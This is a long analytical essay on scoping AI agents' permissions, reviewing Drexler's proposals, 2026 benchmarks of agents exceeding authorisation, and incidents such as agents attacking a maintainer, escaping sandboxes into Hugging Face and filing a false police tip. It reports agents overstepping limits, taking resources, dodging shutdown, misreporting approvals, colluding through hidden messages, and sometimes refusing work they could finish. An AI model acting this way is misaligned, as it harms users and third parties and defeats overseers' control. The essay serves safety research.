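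Yudkowsky's broomstick is a partial counterexample to Drexler's argument, since its goal was bounded but it kept working to make success slightly more certain. The argument therefore holds only if extra effort counts against the service. That is easy to arrange for a translation but harder for a tax return, where a mistake could cost the company far more than another thousand hours of computing.

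Some customers will also want services without natural limits. Drexler's own example is a system with full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that an asset's price will fall, then crash a power grid to make it fall. He accepted that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and had warned in 2015 that people could build a risky system from safe components.

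### Dividing power among rivals

A different proposal leaves some agents with broad tasks but surrounds them with others that can refuse to cooperate. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller (the Mark Miller who worked on object capabilities) and Duettmann argue that different parties should deploy many advanced AI systems at the same time, for different ends, with none in a position to dominate. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design an ideal government. Checks and balances make government slower and less efficient, but Peterson, Miller and Duettmann consider this acceptable in order to reduce much worse risks.

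Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* connects this to least privilege. On its account, the Constitution gave each official only the power the job required and set institutions against one another. In the finance example, the company's agent could prepare payments all year, but the bank's agent would decide whether to release them, and an outside auditor's agent would examine the books. The finance agent would still have broad authority, but none over the bank or the auditor.

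Peterson and her co-authors don't rely on permissions alone, because limits on an agent's actions don't address whether it benefits from misbehaving. They would also select agents carefully, inspect their internal workings, make clear requests, reward cooperation and monitor the effects.

If this worked, it would matter less whether an agent wanted power. According to Foresight Institute, an AI system's drive to acquire resources is not a problem if it can get them only through voluntary cooperation. But this arrangement could fail if one party grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. Voluntary trade doesn't prevent that, since a very capable agent could become dominant through deals that everyone was happy to make. Inside a company, the equivalent would be an efficient finance agent that gradually takes over purchasing and auditing as well, until no other agent can refuse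 it anything.

The rival AIs also have to keep competing with one another. *Welcome New Players* describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. When asked for investment advice, it talked about clouds on the horizon. People found the answer cryptic, but a second AI inferred the bad news and based an investment decision on it. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the institute's book, calls the book very optimistic about AI systems being cooperative. De Witt's result raises the worry that AI systems may cooperate with one another against the people they work for.

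Drexler thought designers could prevent this kind of collusion. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do than among many different systems that each make a single decision, mostly out of sight of the others. It is harder still if one defector can spoil the plan. A company that uses copies of one model for purchasing, payments and auditing every working day has created most of the conditions that make collusion easy.

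### How many decisions can people make?

Both proposals leave important decisions to people, and a large job involves many decisions. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AGI. Yudkowsky compared two designs. In the first, people give the system a short-term objective, check its plan and the likely consequences, observe the results, and then give it another objective. In the second, the system decides for itself what would be good in the long run. He thought the first could well be much easier to build safely.

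Christiano objected that it would be at "a big disadvantage", because people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The burden could also grow exponentially, because people might need advice from other AI systems to decide well, and those systems would need people to make decisions for them too. If each decision required three AI studies, and each study raised another decision, one decision would grow to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 after four rounds. Yudkowsky didn't expect the first design to need more computing power, but this objection is about people's time.

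Drexler was more optimistic about keeping people in charge, but he was mainly discussing strategy. He expected competition to push people to hand over fast tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, so people could consider an AI system's proposals and choose among them. A finance director can decide whether the company should take out a loan. Christiano's objection is strongest for the decisions in between, such as which suppliers to pay late or which disputed invoices to settle. There may be hundreds of these a year, and together they can matter as much as the loan.

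Recent practice supports Christiano on this point. Drexler's 2019 example was a system that translated one sentence at a time, but by 2026 some coding sessions involved 50 or more permission prompts. OpenAI reports how often Codex asks to leave its sandbox and how often the reviewing agent agrees. If both figures apply to the same work, an agent takes roughly 1,400 actions between refusals. These figures measure actions rather than hours, but they show how much work an agent can now do without a person deciding anything.

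Christiano's solution was to consult a person only occasionally. The rest of the time, the system would predict what the person would say and act as if they had said it. He argued that if the original design was safe, this one would fail catastrophically only through bad predictions, and that most bad predictions would cause ordinary mistakes. For example, a system doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user wouldn't give instructions that would get the user killed.

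Yudkowsky thought that predicting people reliably enough would be much harder than getting a cautious system to do a limited job, avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large ones. In one of his examples, a person makes a certain remark in only one round of instructions out of a hundred. The best prediction for any given round is that the person won't make the remark, but it could be disastrous if nobody ever makes it. Suppose an accountant has a 1% chance each week of noticing that something is badly wrong. Over 100 weeks, she has a 63% chance of noticing at least once, but a system that always predicts her most likely response will predict no complaint in any of those weeks.

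So a company can't preserve the accountant's control just by automating her approvals. Even if the system issued a separate, narrow grant for every step, a year of grants based on predictions of what she would approve might give the agent much the same freedom as one large grant.

### The planner's authority

Somebody also has to divide the work, which Drexler described as a specialist job. In a later report, he added that choosing services, configuring them and supplying their resources are all bounded tasks. Planning a department's work for the month is a limited job, but it may affect everything the department does.

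An agent's authority includes whatever other services will do at its request. Suppose a planning agent's only permission is to assign work to ten services. Through them, it may be the only agent in its department that can affect the payroll, supplier payments and tax returns in the same afternoon. A list of permissions would still make it look like the least powerful agent there, because it can't open the payroll or pay anyone itself.

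The rule that an agent can pass on only rights it has doesn't solve this. If the planner has to delegate every permission from its own grant, that grant must cover the whole department. If a separate system issues the permissions, the planner can hold very few, but the tasks it writes for the services still influence which permissions they receive. To learn more about the staff, for example, a planner could add a step to "check payroll for anomalies" and ask for a detailed summary.

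Drexler suggested treating planners as advisers and training them so they have no reason to manipulate their clients. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the finance director accepts it and nothing otherwise. An honest description has a 50% chance of persuading her, while one that hides the risks has a 90% chance. A planner that maximises the expected result scores 5 if it describes the plan honestly and 9 if it deceives her. If developers instead score the plan on how well it would work if she accepted it, both descriptions score 10 and the planner gains nothing by deceiving her.

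This removes one incentive to mislead, but the planner may still choose plans that give its services wide access, because that access often makes a plan work better. Drexler also warned that competition could favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

His other safeguard is to have several different systems propose plans and several others criticise them, so that one honest critic can expose a bad plan. Ideally, each system would start afresh and see only the information relevant to its problem. That is difficult for a planner running a department, which has to know in March what happened in January. As a compromise modelled on the catalogue in Drexler's engineering system, the company could start a new copy of the planner each month and let it read the accounts and a log of past decisions, which people can inspect, instead of private notes from its predecessor.

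### When division keeps grants narrow

Dividing a large task preserves most of the benefit of scoping under five conditions:

1. Each piece needs much less access than the whole job, or needs it for much less time.
2. Each service loses its access when its piece ends, and anything the next service needs passes through records that people can inspect.
3. The planner can't widen a service's permissions by changing the description of its task. People or fixed rules set the limits for each kind of work.
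4. Some person or system outside the planner's control can refuse the most consequential steps, and doesn't run on a copy of the same model.
5. People make few enough decisions to give each one proper attention, and those decisions include the ones that determine how much access the services get.

Some work fails the first condition. To find out whether an employee has set up a fake supplier, an investigator may need to compare the payroll, the supplier list and the bank records, because none of them looks suspicious on its own. Splitting the records among three services that can't share data would hide the fraud. The company could instead build a small program that reads all three and reports only bank accounts that belong to both an employee and a supplier. The investigating agent would then need very little access, but this works only if somebody already knows what kind of fraud to look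 for. An agent told to find anything unusual would still need to read nearly everything.

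## Do current agents keep to the authority they are given?

No matter how carefully a company divides its work, its agents can usually do things nobody asked them to do. The accountant's agent may need access to a whole finance folder to find two ledgers, and then only its own restraint keeps it out of the other files. Several research groups tested this restraint in 2026. In most tests, agents stayed within their authority most of the time, but a few models overstepped in more than half of their runs. Agents that overstepped usually did so to finish the job, and the researchers found little sign of agents gathering power for later use.

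### How often agents overstep

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised. They used these to build AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks made up of the 44 original cases and 242 variations that change the setting, the stakes or the kind of pressure on the agent. Each task has an instruction, a description of what counts as finishing, and a list of actions the instruction doesn't cover.

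In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a software error and consult a forum about it. The agent is allowed to read the forum but not to post from the user's account. One agent found the right fix, but it also published some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Changing the harness alone can affect the rate, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9% in the third. Overstepping was about as common in runs where the agent finished the task (19.1%) as it was overall.

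*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) reports much higher rates on a harsher test. Its Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 cases, each with a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. For example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs, but it could improve the draft by looking through private customer records and a manager's mailbox. There is no attacker, but the results of permitted steps contain details that make the forbidden step look like a natural next one.

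The researchers tested 13 models and analysed 25,207 runs. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Finished the task | Overstepped | Finished without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
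| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that finished the most tasks also overstepped the most. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped at the lowest rate, but it did so little of the work that it had few opportunities. The better models rarely, if ever, needed to overstep. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run by some model finished the job within its limits.

But more capable agents don't always overstep more. The largest Qwen model overstepped less than a much smaller one, and Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how many tasks an agent finished and how often it exceeded its authority.

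Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. The way they selected cases pushed the rates up, because an automatic filter accepted a case only if agents took a forbidden step in at least two of eight trial runs. One of the two models in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then had the highest rate in the main test. A person who checked 20 of the finished cases found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, so some agents may have had less choice than the design intended.

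The most common violation was reading data that the task didn't call for, and agents tended to do this early in a run. Later, they were more likely to widen the task or keep working after they should have stopped. The early violations are harder to undo because their effects carry over.

How careful a model looks can depend on the kind of limit being tested. *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the study that found agents choosing unnecessarily powerful tools, gave 11 models a choice of six tools in each of its 544 scenarios. All six could do the job, but three had more privilege than it required. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, using one of those three too early in 64.9% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of three models below 10%, but it overstepped in 57% of runs in Cao and colleagues' test. Apparently, a model can usually avoid tools with excess privilege and still overstep in other ways,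 such as reading a manager's mailbox without being asked.

### What leads agents to overstep

Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure on the agent was malicious. Agents overstepped their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when they faced planted instructions or forged approvals (17.6%). The ordinary pressures, which a defence that only detects attacks would miss, included vague instructions, a slow official procedure, and a colleague without authority who made a request sound reasonable.

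Agents weren't reliably more careful when overstepping would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. They overstepped 17.9% of the time in those tasks and 20.8% of the time in matched tasks without such harm, a difference that could be due to chance. More reasoning made almost no difference, with agents overstepping in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.

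Clear instructions can make a large difference to whether coding agents stay within their authority. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examines agents that take unrequested actions during harmless work, such as deleting a file they should have left alone, and treats this as a failure to infer what the user has authorised. According to a survey of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the measured rate of such actions for Claude Code was 0.0% when the prompt stated the limits of the task and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. An agent that depends this heavily on one sentence may be following it with little ability to infer the task's limits for itself.

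In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) changed one condition at a time to find out what leads agents to take forbidden shortcuts. They wrote seven realistic command-line tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that resembles the behaviour theories of power-seeking predict. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget and can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The shortcuts in other tasks include disabling the controls that are about to shut down the agent's machine, using an account with higher privileges, and leaving hidden notes for the agent's future sessions.

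Ten models attempted eight versions of each of the seven tasks three times, for 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 runs.

The next table shows how each change affected the rate:

| Change | Compared with | Effect, in percentage points |
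|---|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | The ordinary version | +15.7 |
| The policy allows the shortcut | The ordinary version | +6.2 |
| The policy is vague about the shortcut | The ordinary version | +4.8 |
| The stakes are critical | The ordinary version | 0.0 |
| The stakes are existential as well as critical | Critical stakes alone | −0.5 |
| The shortcut is allowed but useless | The shortcut is allowed and useful | −7.6 |

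In the ordinary version, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure didn't work, they took it in 37 of 210, but still left it alone in more than four-fifths of runs. Raising the stakes without changing the agents' options had almost no effect.

A temporary fault can lead agents to use more powerful tools than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the weaker tools returned errors, such as a lost connection, the first time an agent tried them. GPT-5.2 went straight to a more powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single weaker tool and in 35 after trying two.

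*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reran all 544 scenarios in October 2026 and, for the three smallest models, also ran a version without these errors. Qwen3-8B used a more powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without the errors and 70.4% with them. Every weaker tool would have worked on the second try, so the agents could have succeeded without a more powerful one.

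Ordinary safety training may not stop agents from using more privilege than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested two models before and after training to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but one used unnecessary privilege only slightly less often (62.5% of scenarios, down from 68.8%) and the other used it more often (60.7%, up from 50.4%). Training models directly to choose weaker tools worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%.

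In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents overstepped less often when they consulted the user before finishing a task, at a rate of 14.0% compared with 21.6% in other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. This doesn't prove that asking reduced overstepping, since agents may have been more likely to ask when the limits were easy to notice.

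The user in this experiment was also a language model, instructed to refuse anything outside the task. Yan's August experiment showed that real people are much more lenient, so asking the user might restrain an agent less in practice.

### Is overstepping a form of power-seeking?

Much of this behaviour has little to do with power. An agent that posts on a forum without permission has exceeded its authority, but it hasn't gained any resources or control. The 19.2% from AuthorizationBench therefore doesn't show whether agents seek power.

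*Instrumental Choices* comes closer to testing for power-seeking because its shortcuts include taking resources and avoiding shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and found evidence in 83 that the agent took the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of the 83, it had tried the official procedure first. In 69, it had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limits, so ignorance of the rules is not a good general explanation.

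GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 responded differently to the same budget problem. GLM-5.1 cut the service's costs as far as was safe but was still 500 credits short. It took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department could reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete.

Some of the agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. The researchers don't regard these statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

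However, instrumental convergence doesn't require such planning. GLM-5.1 took another team's credits because they helped with its task, as the theory predicts. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts also supports the theory, since agents rarely used an allowed shortcut that wouldn't help them. The differences in the table imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from versions in which the policy allowed the shortcut, so those agents acquired something useful without breaking a rule.

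There is less evidence that agents accumulate power across tasks. Three tasks produced most of the cases, and the other four together produced only 13. Those four included the task that offered the clearest chance to keep something for later, by leaving hidden notes for future sessions. But the agents had no long-running memory and no later tasks to prepare for, so they had little reason to accumulate anything.

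*SysAdmin* (2026), which set out to measure power-seeking directly, also found low rates. A language model judged the runs and flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of them overall, with resource acquisition in 0.87% and self-preservation in 0.34%. The researchers also explicitly instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, to check that their method could detect it.

Training may also make models more inclined to seek power. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released saved versions from different stages of training. In the last stage, the developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which software checks the model's answers to problems in subjects such as maths and coding and rewards correct ones. If these rewards encouraged power-seeking,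 the later versions should show more of it.

Sixteen versions of the model answered the same 76 prompts, which covered topics such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of itself and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the behaviour. The share of answers that did was 25.0% before the model was trained on people's preferences and then with reinforcement learning. It rose to 38.2% after the preference training, peaked at 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% in the final version. For a larger model from the same family, the share was 35.5% before these two stages and 22.4% in the final version.

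These results count against the simple idea that rewarding a model for success makes it steadily more power-seeking. They are weak evidence about agents, though, because the model only wrote answers and had no tools. Some prompts also invited bad behaviour. One included an instruction to add steps "that humans may not immediately notice" to plans for dealing with climate sceptics at a conference. Money and extra computers are also of little use in solving a maths problem, so training on longer tasks in which resources help might have a different effect.

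In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warned against reading too much into examples of misbehaviour. They compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim would learn to form sentences. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Much of Nim's signing could be explained as repeating signs until food arrived.

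Summerfield and colleagues thought AI researchers were making similar mistakes. They criticised the researchers for relying on striking anecdotes, leaving out control conditions, and describing models as if they had human thoughts and intentions. They also asked for clearer theories of what would count as evidence of scheming, including more mundane explanations of the same behaviour.

The 2026 benchmarks address some of these criticisms. They count all the runs instead of only the most dramatic, and *Instrumental Choices* and AuthorizationBench both compare matched versions of a task. But most of the results still fit the mundane explanation that agents are too eager to finish their work. To rule it out, researchers would need to find agents acquiring resources that don't help with the current task, or keeping resources after the task ends.

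### How much depends on the definition

All of these rates depend on somebody's view of what the user authorised. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instructs its judge, a language model, to consider what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. This is a sensible standard, but reasonable users differ about what they think a request authorises.

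Zhang and colleagues asked a person to label 100 of their runs. In 97 of them, the person agreed with the judge about whether the agent had overstepped. In one of the other three, a musician asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers, with a short memo. The person thought this went beyond the request, while the judge treated the additions as helpful context.

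Agreement is lower when the behaviour is harder to define. People rejected 11 of the 51 cases that the judge in *SysAdmin* had flagged as power-seeking. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the same answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of them on average. The two agreed on only 55% at the peak of the curve, and random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. They agreed on 88% of the final version's answers, so the low rate at the end is more reliable than the height of the peak.

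Scoring by fixed rules avoids disagreements between judges but misses violations the researchers didn't foresee. Cao and colleagues counted a violation only if an agent's action matched one on a list prepared for that case. AuthorizationBench also has a list for each task, so an agent that overstepped in an unlisted way would have passed both tests.

A small change in the definition of excessive privilege can also change the result greatly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* counted an agent's use of a powerful tool as excessive only if the agent hadn't yet tried all three weaker ones. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 used too much privilege in 18.0% of scenarios in the October rerun. But it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of them, usually after each weaker tool had failed once. The weaker tools would have worked on a second attempt, so one could reasonably call nearly all of these uses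 unnecessary.

The October rerun also differed on Llama-3.1-8B, which used too much privilege in 12.9% of scenarios, compared with 55.9% in the original study. The two studies set up the model somewhat differently and listed the tools in different orders. Their results for most of the larger models were much closer.

Tests that measure only overstepping can also give a useless agent a good score. In the October rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used too much privilege in 1.5% of scenarios, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It often tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Some people would prefer this to an agent that always finds a way to finish the task, but they would still have to do the work themselves. *DelegationBench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AuthorizationBench and cites other tests in which models often refused or delayed work the user had authorised.

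AuthorizationBench also measures whether agents refrain from forbidden actions when nothing stops them, so Zhang and colleagues deliberately left those actions technically possible. For example, an agent in their test may be able to delete a file without having its user's approval to do so. The 19.2% therefore doesn't measure how often agents would get past a working permission check.

Task-scoped grants would have prevented some of these violations but not others. An agent that only needed to read a forum could have been given read-only access, which would have stopped it from posting the user's code. But the musician's agent had to send an email, and permission to send it wouldn't have limited what the agent wrote. A system like PAuth could have checked the recipient and perhaps an exact list of dates, but only if the instruction had been that precise.

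The tests were also short. Zhang and colleagues allowed each agent five minutes and 35 turns, and Cao and colleagues tested single sessions with a single user, so neither study shows what an agent would do over months of work. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues used one of the stronger ones, Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the tasks and to judge the runs, but they didn't test it as an agent.

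### When a narrow grant blocks the way

Task scoping may itself create a risk, though this is an inference from these experiments, none of which tested it. If a grant leaves out a permission the task needs, the agent has no permitted way to finish the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw violations rise the most in that condition.

Systems that choose permissions automatically would fairly often leave agents without a working official procedure, since about a fifth of Noyan's grants lacked something the task needed. If a fifth of all grants were too narrow and agents took forbidden shortcuts at the rates in *Instrumental Choices* (1.9% when the official procedure worked and 17.6% when it didn't), the overall rate would rise from 1.9% to about 5%.

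The real effect could be much smaller. Two models took most of the shortcuts in that experiment, and the shortcut stayed open when the official procedure closed. A well-enforced grant might close both. If the accountant's agent can't finish without the payroll and has no route to it, the task will fail. The risk comes from routes the company has overlooked, such as a colleague's password in a shared file or a general-purpose tool that can do more than its name suggests.

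Agents can run into restrictions often, and they don't always give up at the first refusal. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under a strict security policy based on NIST guidance. The policy blocked at least one action in 675 of 2,051 runs. Runs that hit the restriction on network access averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for restrictions on privileges. Repeated attempts give an agent more chances to find a gap in a rule, even when it isn't trying to get around the rule.

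Giving agents an approved way to report that they are stuck may reduce violations. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested this in a follow-up experiment with the two Gemini models and the three tasks with the most violations. With the official procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, compared with 4 of 18 when they could report that they were stuck. Either reminding them of the policy or stating the limit in the prompt had the same effect. The samples are small, and most of the remaining violations came from the budget task, in which a single transfer would immediately solve the agent's problem.

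A company that grants narrow permissions could therefore let its agents stop and explain what is missing, and count this as an acceptable result. The accountant would then have to decide whether the task needs the extra permission.

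## Would task scoping have stopped the incidents of 2026?

Agents in benchmarks can overstep because the researchers leave the forbidden actions possible. In the real incidents of 2026, whether a narrower grant would have helped depends largely on how the agent became able to overstep. In some incidents, the agent used excess access, which somebody had given it but its task didn't need. In others, a boundary failed and the agent reached something its grant already excluded.

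In February, an agent with more access than it needed deleted a Meta researcher's email. The researcher had told it only to suggest deletions. Read-only access would have been enough for that task and would have prevented the agent from deleting anything. The researcher would then have had to delete the messages by hand or give the agent permission to delete only the messages on its list, which is a small inconvenience. Deleting the email gave the agent no resources or control, so it seems to have been rushing ahead with a job rather than seeking power.

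### Open internet access in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a much more serious case in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving agents tasks such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

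In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI stopped the runs on 28 July, within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic.

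AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools and partly to match a human attacker's conditions. None of them broke out of the test environment. If the agents could only have downloaded files from approved sites, with no way to create accounts, post or upload, they couldn't have contacted the maintainer. They could still have solved the challenge, because it had an intended solution inside the simulated network. But a test with those restrictions might underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model and an ordinary internet connection.

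AISI used finer network controls in its other evaluations, so it evidently found their drawbacks acceptable there. Changing the system after the incident was slower. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests.

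Giving the agents clearer instructions would have been easier than narrowing their permissions, and AISI hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference better information would have made. The researchers simulated the moment before the malicious code change and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Even with 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction might have worked better in the user's prompt, where such limits usually appear. But withholding the permission needed for the attack, if properly enforced, would have stopped it in all 25 runs.

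When asked separately, Mythos 5 often answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person. During the task, however, it tended to find poor reasons for treating its target as simulated. For example, it took instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they concede that motives are hard to analyse.

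AISI also thinks the agents acted as they did to complete the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, the condition that most increased violations in *Instrumental Choices*. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

One detail, a real instance of carry-over, fits the theory of power-seeking better. An agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Ending each agent's access when its run ended would not have removed those accounts, but withholding permission to create them would have prevented them.

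### Access that nobody meant to give

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during Anthropic's own cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

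On Anthropic's side, this was excess access, since the models didn't have to get past anything to go online. The organisations they reached did have boundaries, and those failed. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents without disrupting the exercises, which were supposed to run offline. Anthropic had therefore chosen a suitable grant but never put it into effect.

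Anthropic also didn't know exactly which runs had been online. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents, and it found the fourth in a set that the scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. Anthropic reports that the models kept trying to solve their exercises, apart from some that tried to abandon the task, and that they didn't coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. That looks much more like excessive persistence than an attempt to accumulate power.

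### When the grant was already narrow

The grant of authority that would have helped AISI resembles the one OpenAI's agents already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations in which agents worked in sandboxes without internet access. The agents could install software packages through an internal service, and in many environments they weren't supposed to communicate with one another.

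Between May and July, agents got past these limits. They left messages for one another in the package service, reached the internet, and eventually ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It quarantined the internal research model mainly responsible and delayed some training of new models.

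OpenAI could have narrowed the grant further by installing the necessary packages beforehand and removing the connection to the shared service. This would have closed the route the agents took. It would have been feasible for a fixed set of 898 tasks, though somebody would have had to predict what software each agent might need. In object-capability terms, the shared service connected workspaces that were meant to be separate. It also had its own internet access, so a flaw in it could give the agents authority far beyond installing packages.

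OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents used flaws that nobody knew about, so this was not a case of carelessly granting too many permissions. Even a permission that a task needs can let a capable agent escape if the software behind it is faulty.

OpenAI identifies cheating on the evaluation as a primary motive for the attack. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Many agents already had the answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader had no such check, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

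Some agents then went beyond their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that could be useful to the whole group. One considered helping another agent and observed that "our task doesn't benefit", but thought the group might find a method that worked generally. Agents also kept control of an application on another company's platform and used it as a base for later attacks. This incident is the best real example so far of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts because, unlike the benchmarks, it clearly shows agents acquiring things that didn't help with their current task and keeping access for later.

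But the agents may not have valued access for their own ends. They readily adopted goals from one another. One stopped because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating came from training models to work in groups. An agent that collects passwords because its peers ask for them is still dangerous, but limiting whom it listens to might help as much as limiting what it can gain.

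Much of this evidence comes from the models' written reasoning and from OpenAI's investigation of itself. OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices forming their own view of what the models had done, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

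### Smaller cases from ordinary work

Apart from the deleted email, the incidents so far happened in cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less severe behaviour, with minimal real-world effects. According to a summary by the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026), the cases detailed in the report came from jobs such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data.

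The best-known incident is the false police tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Anderson (2026) describes a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

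| What Claude did | How it was possible | Narrower grant | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the police a false tip | Excess access | Permission to read pages and fill in forms, but not submit them | It couldn't finish example tasks that end with a submission |
| Submitted forms to a government site | Excess access | The same | None, because the task should have ended before submission |
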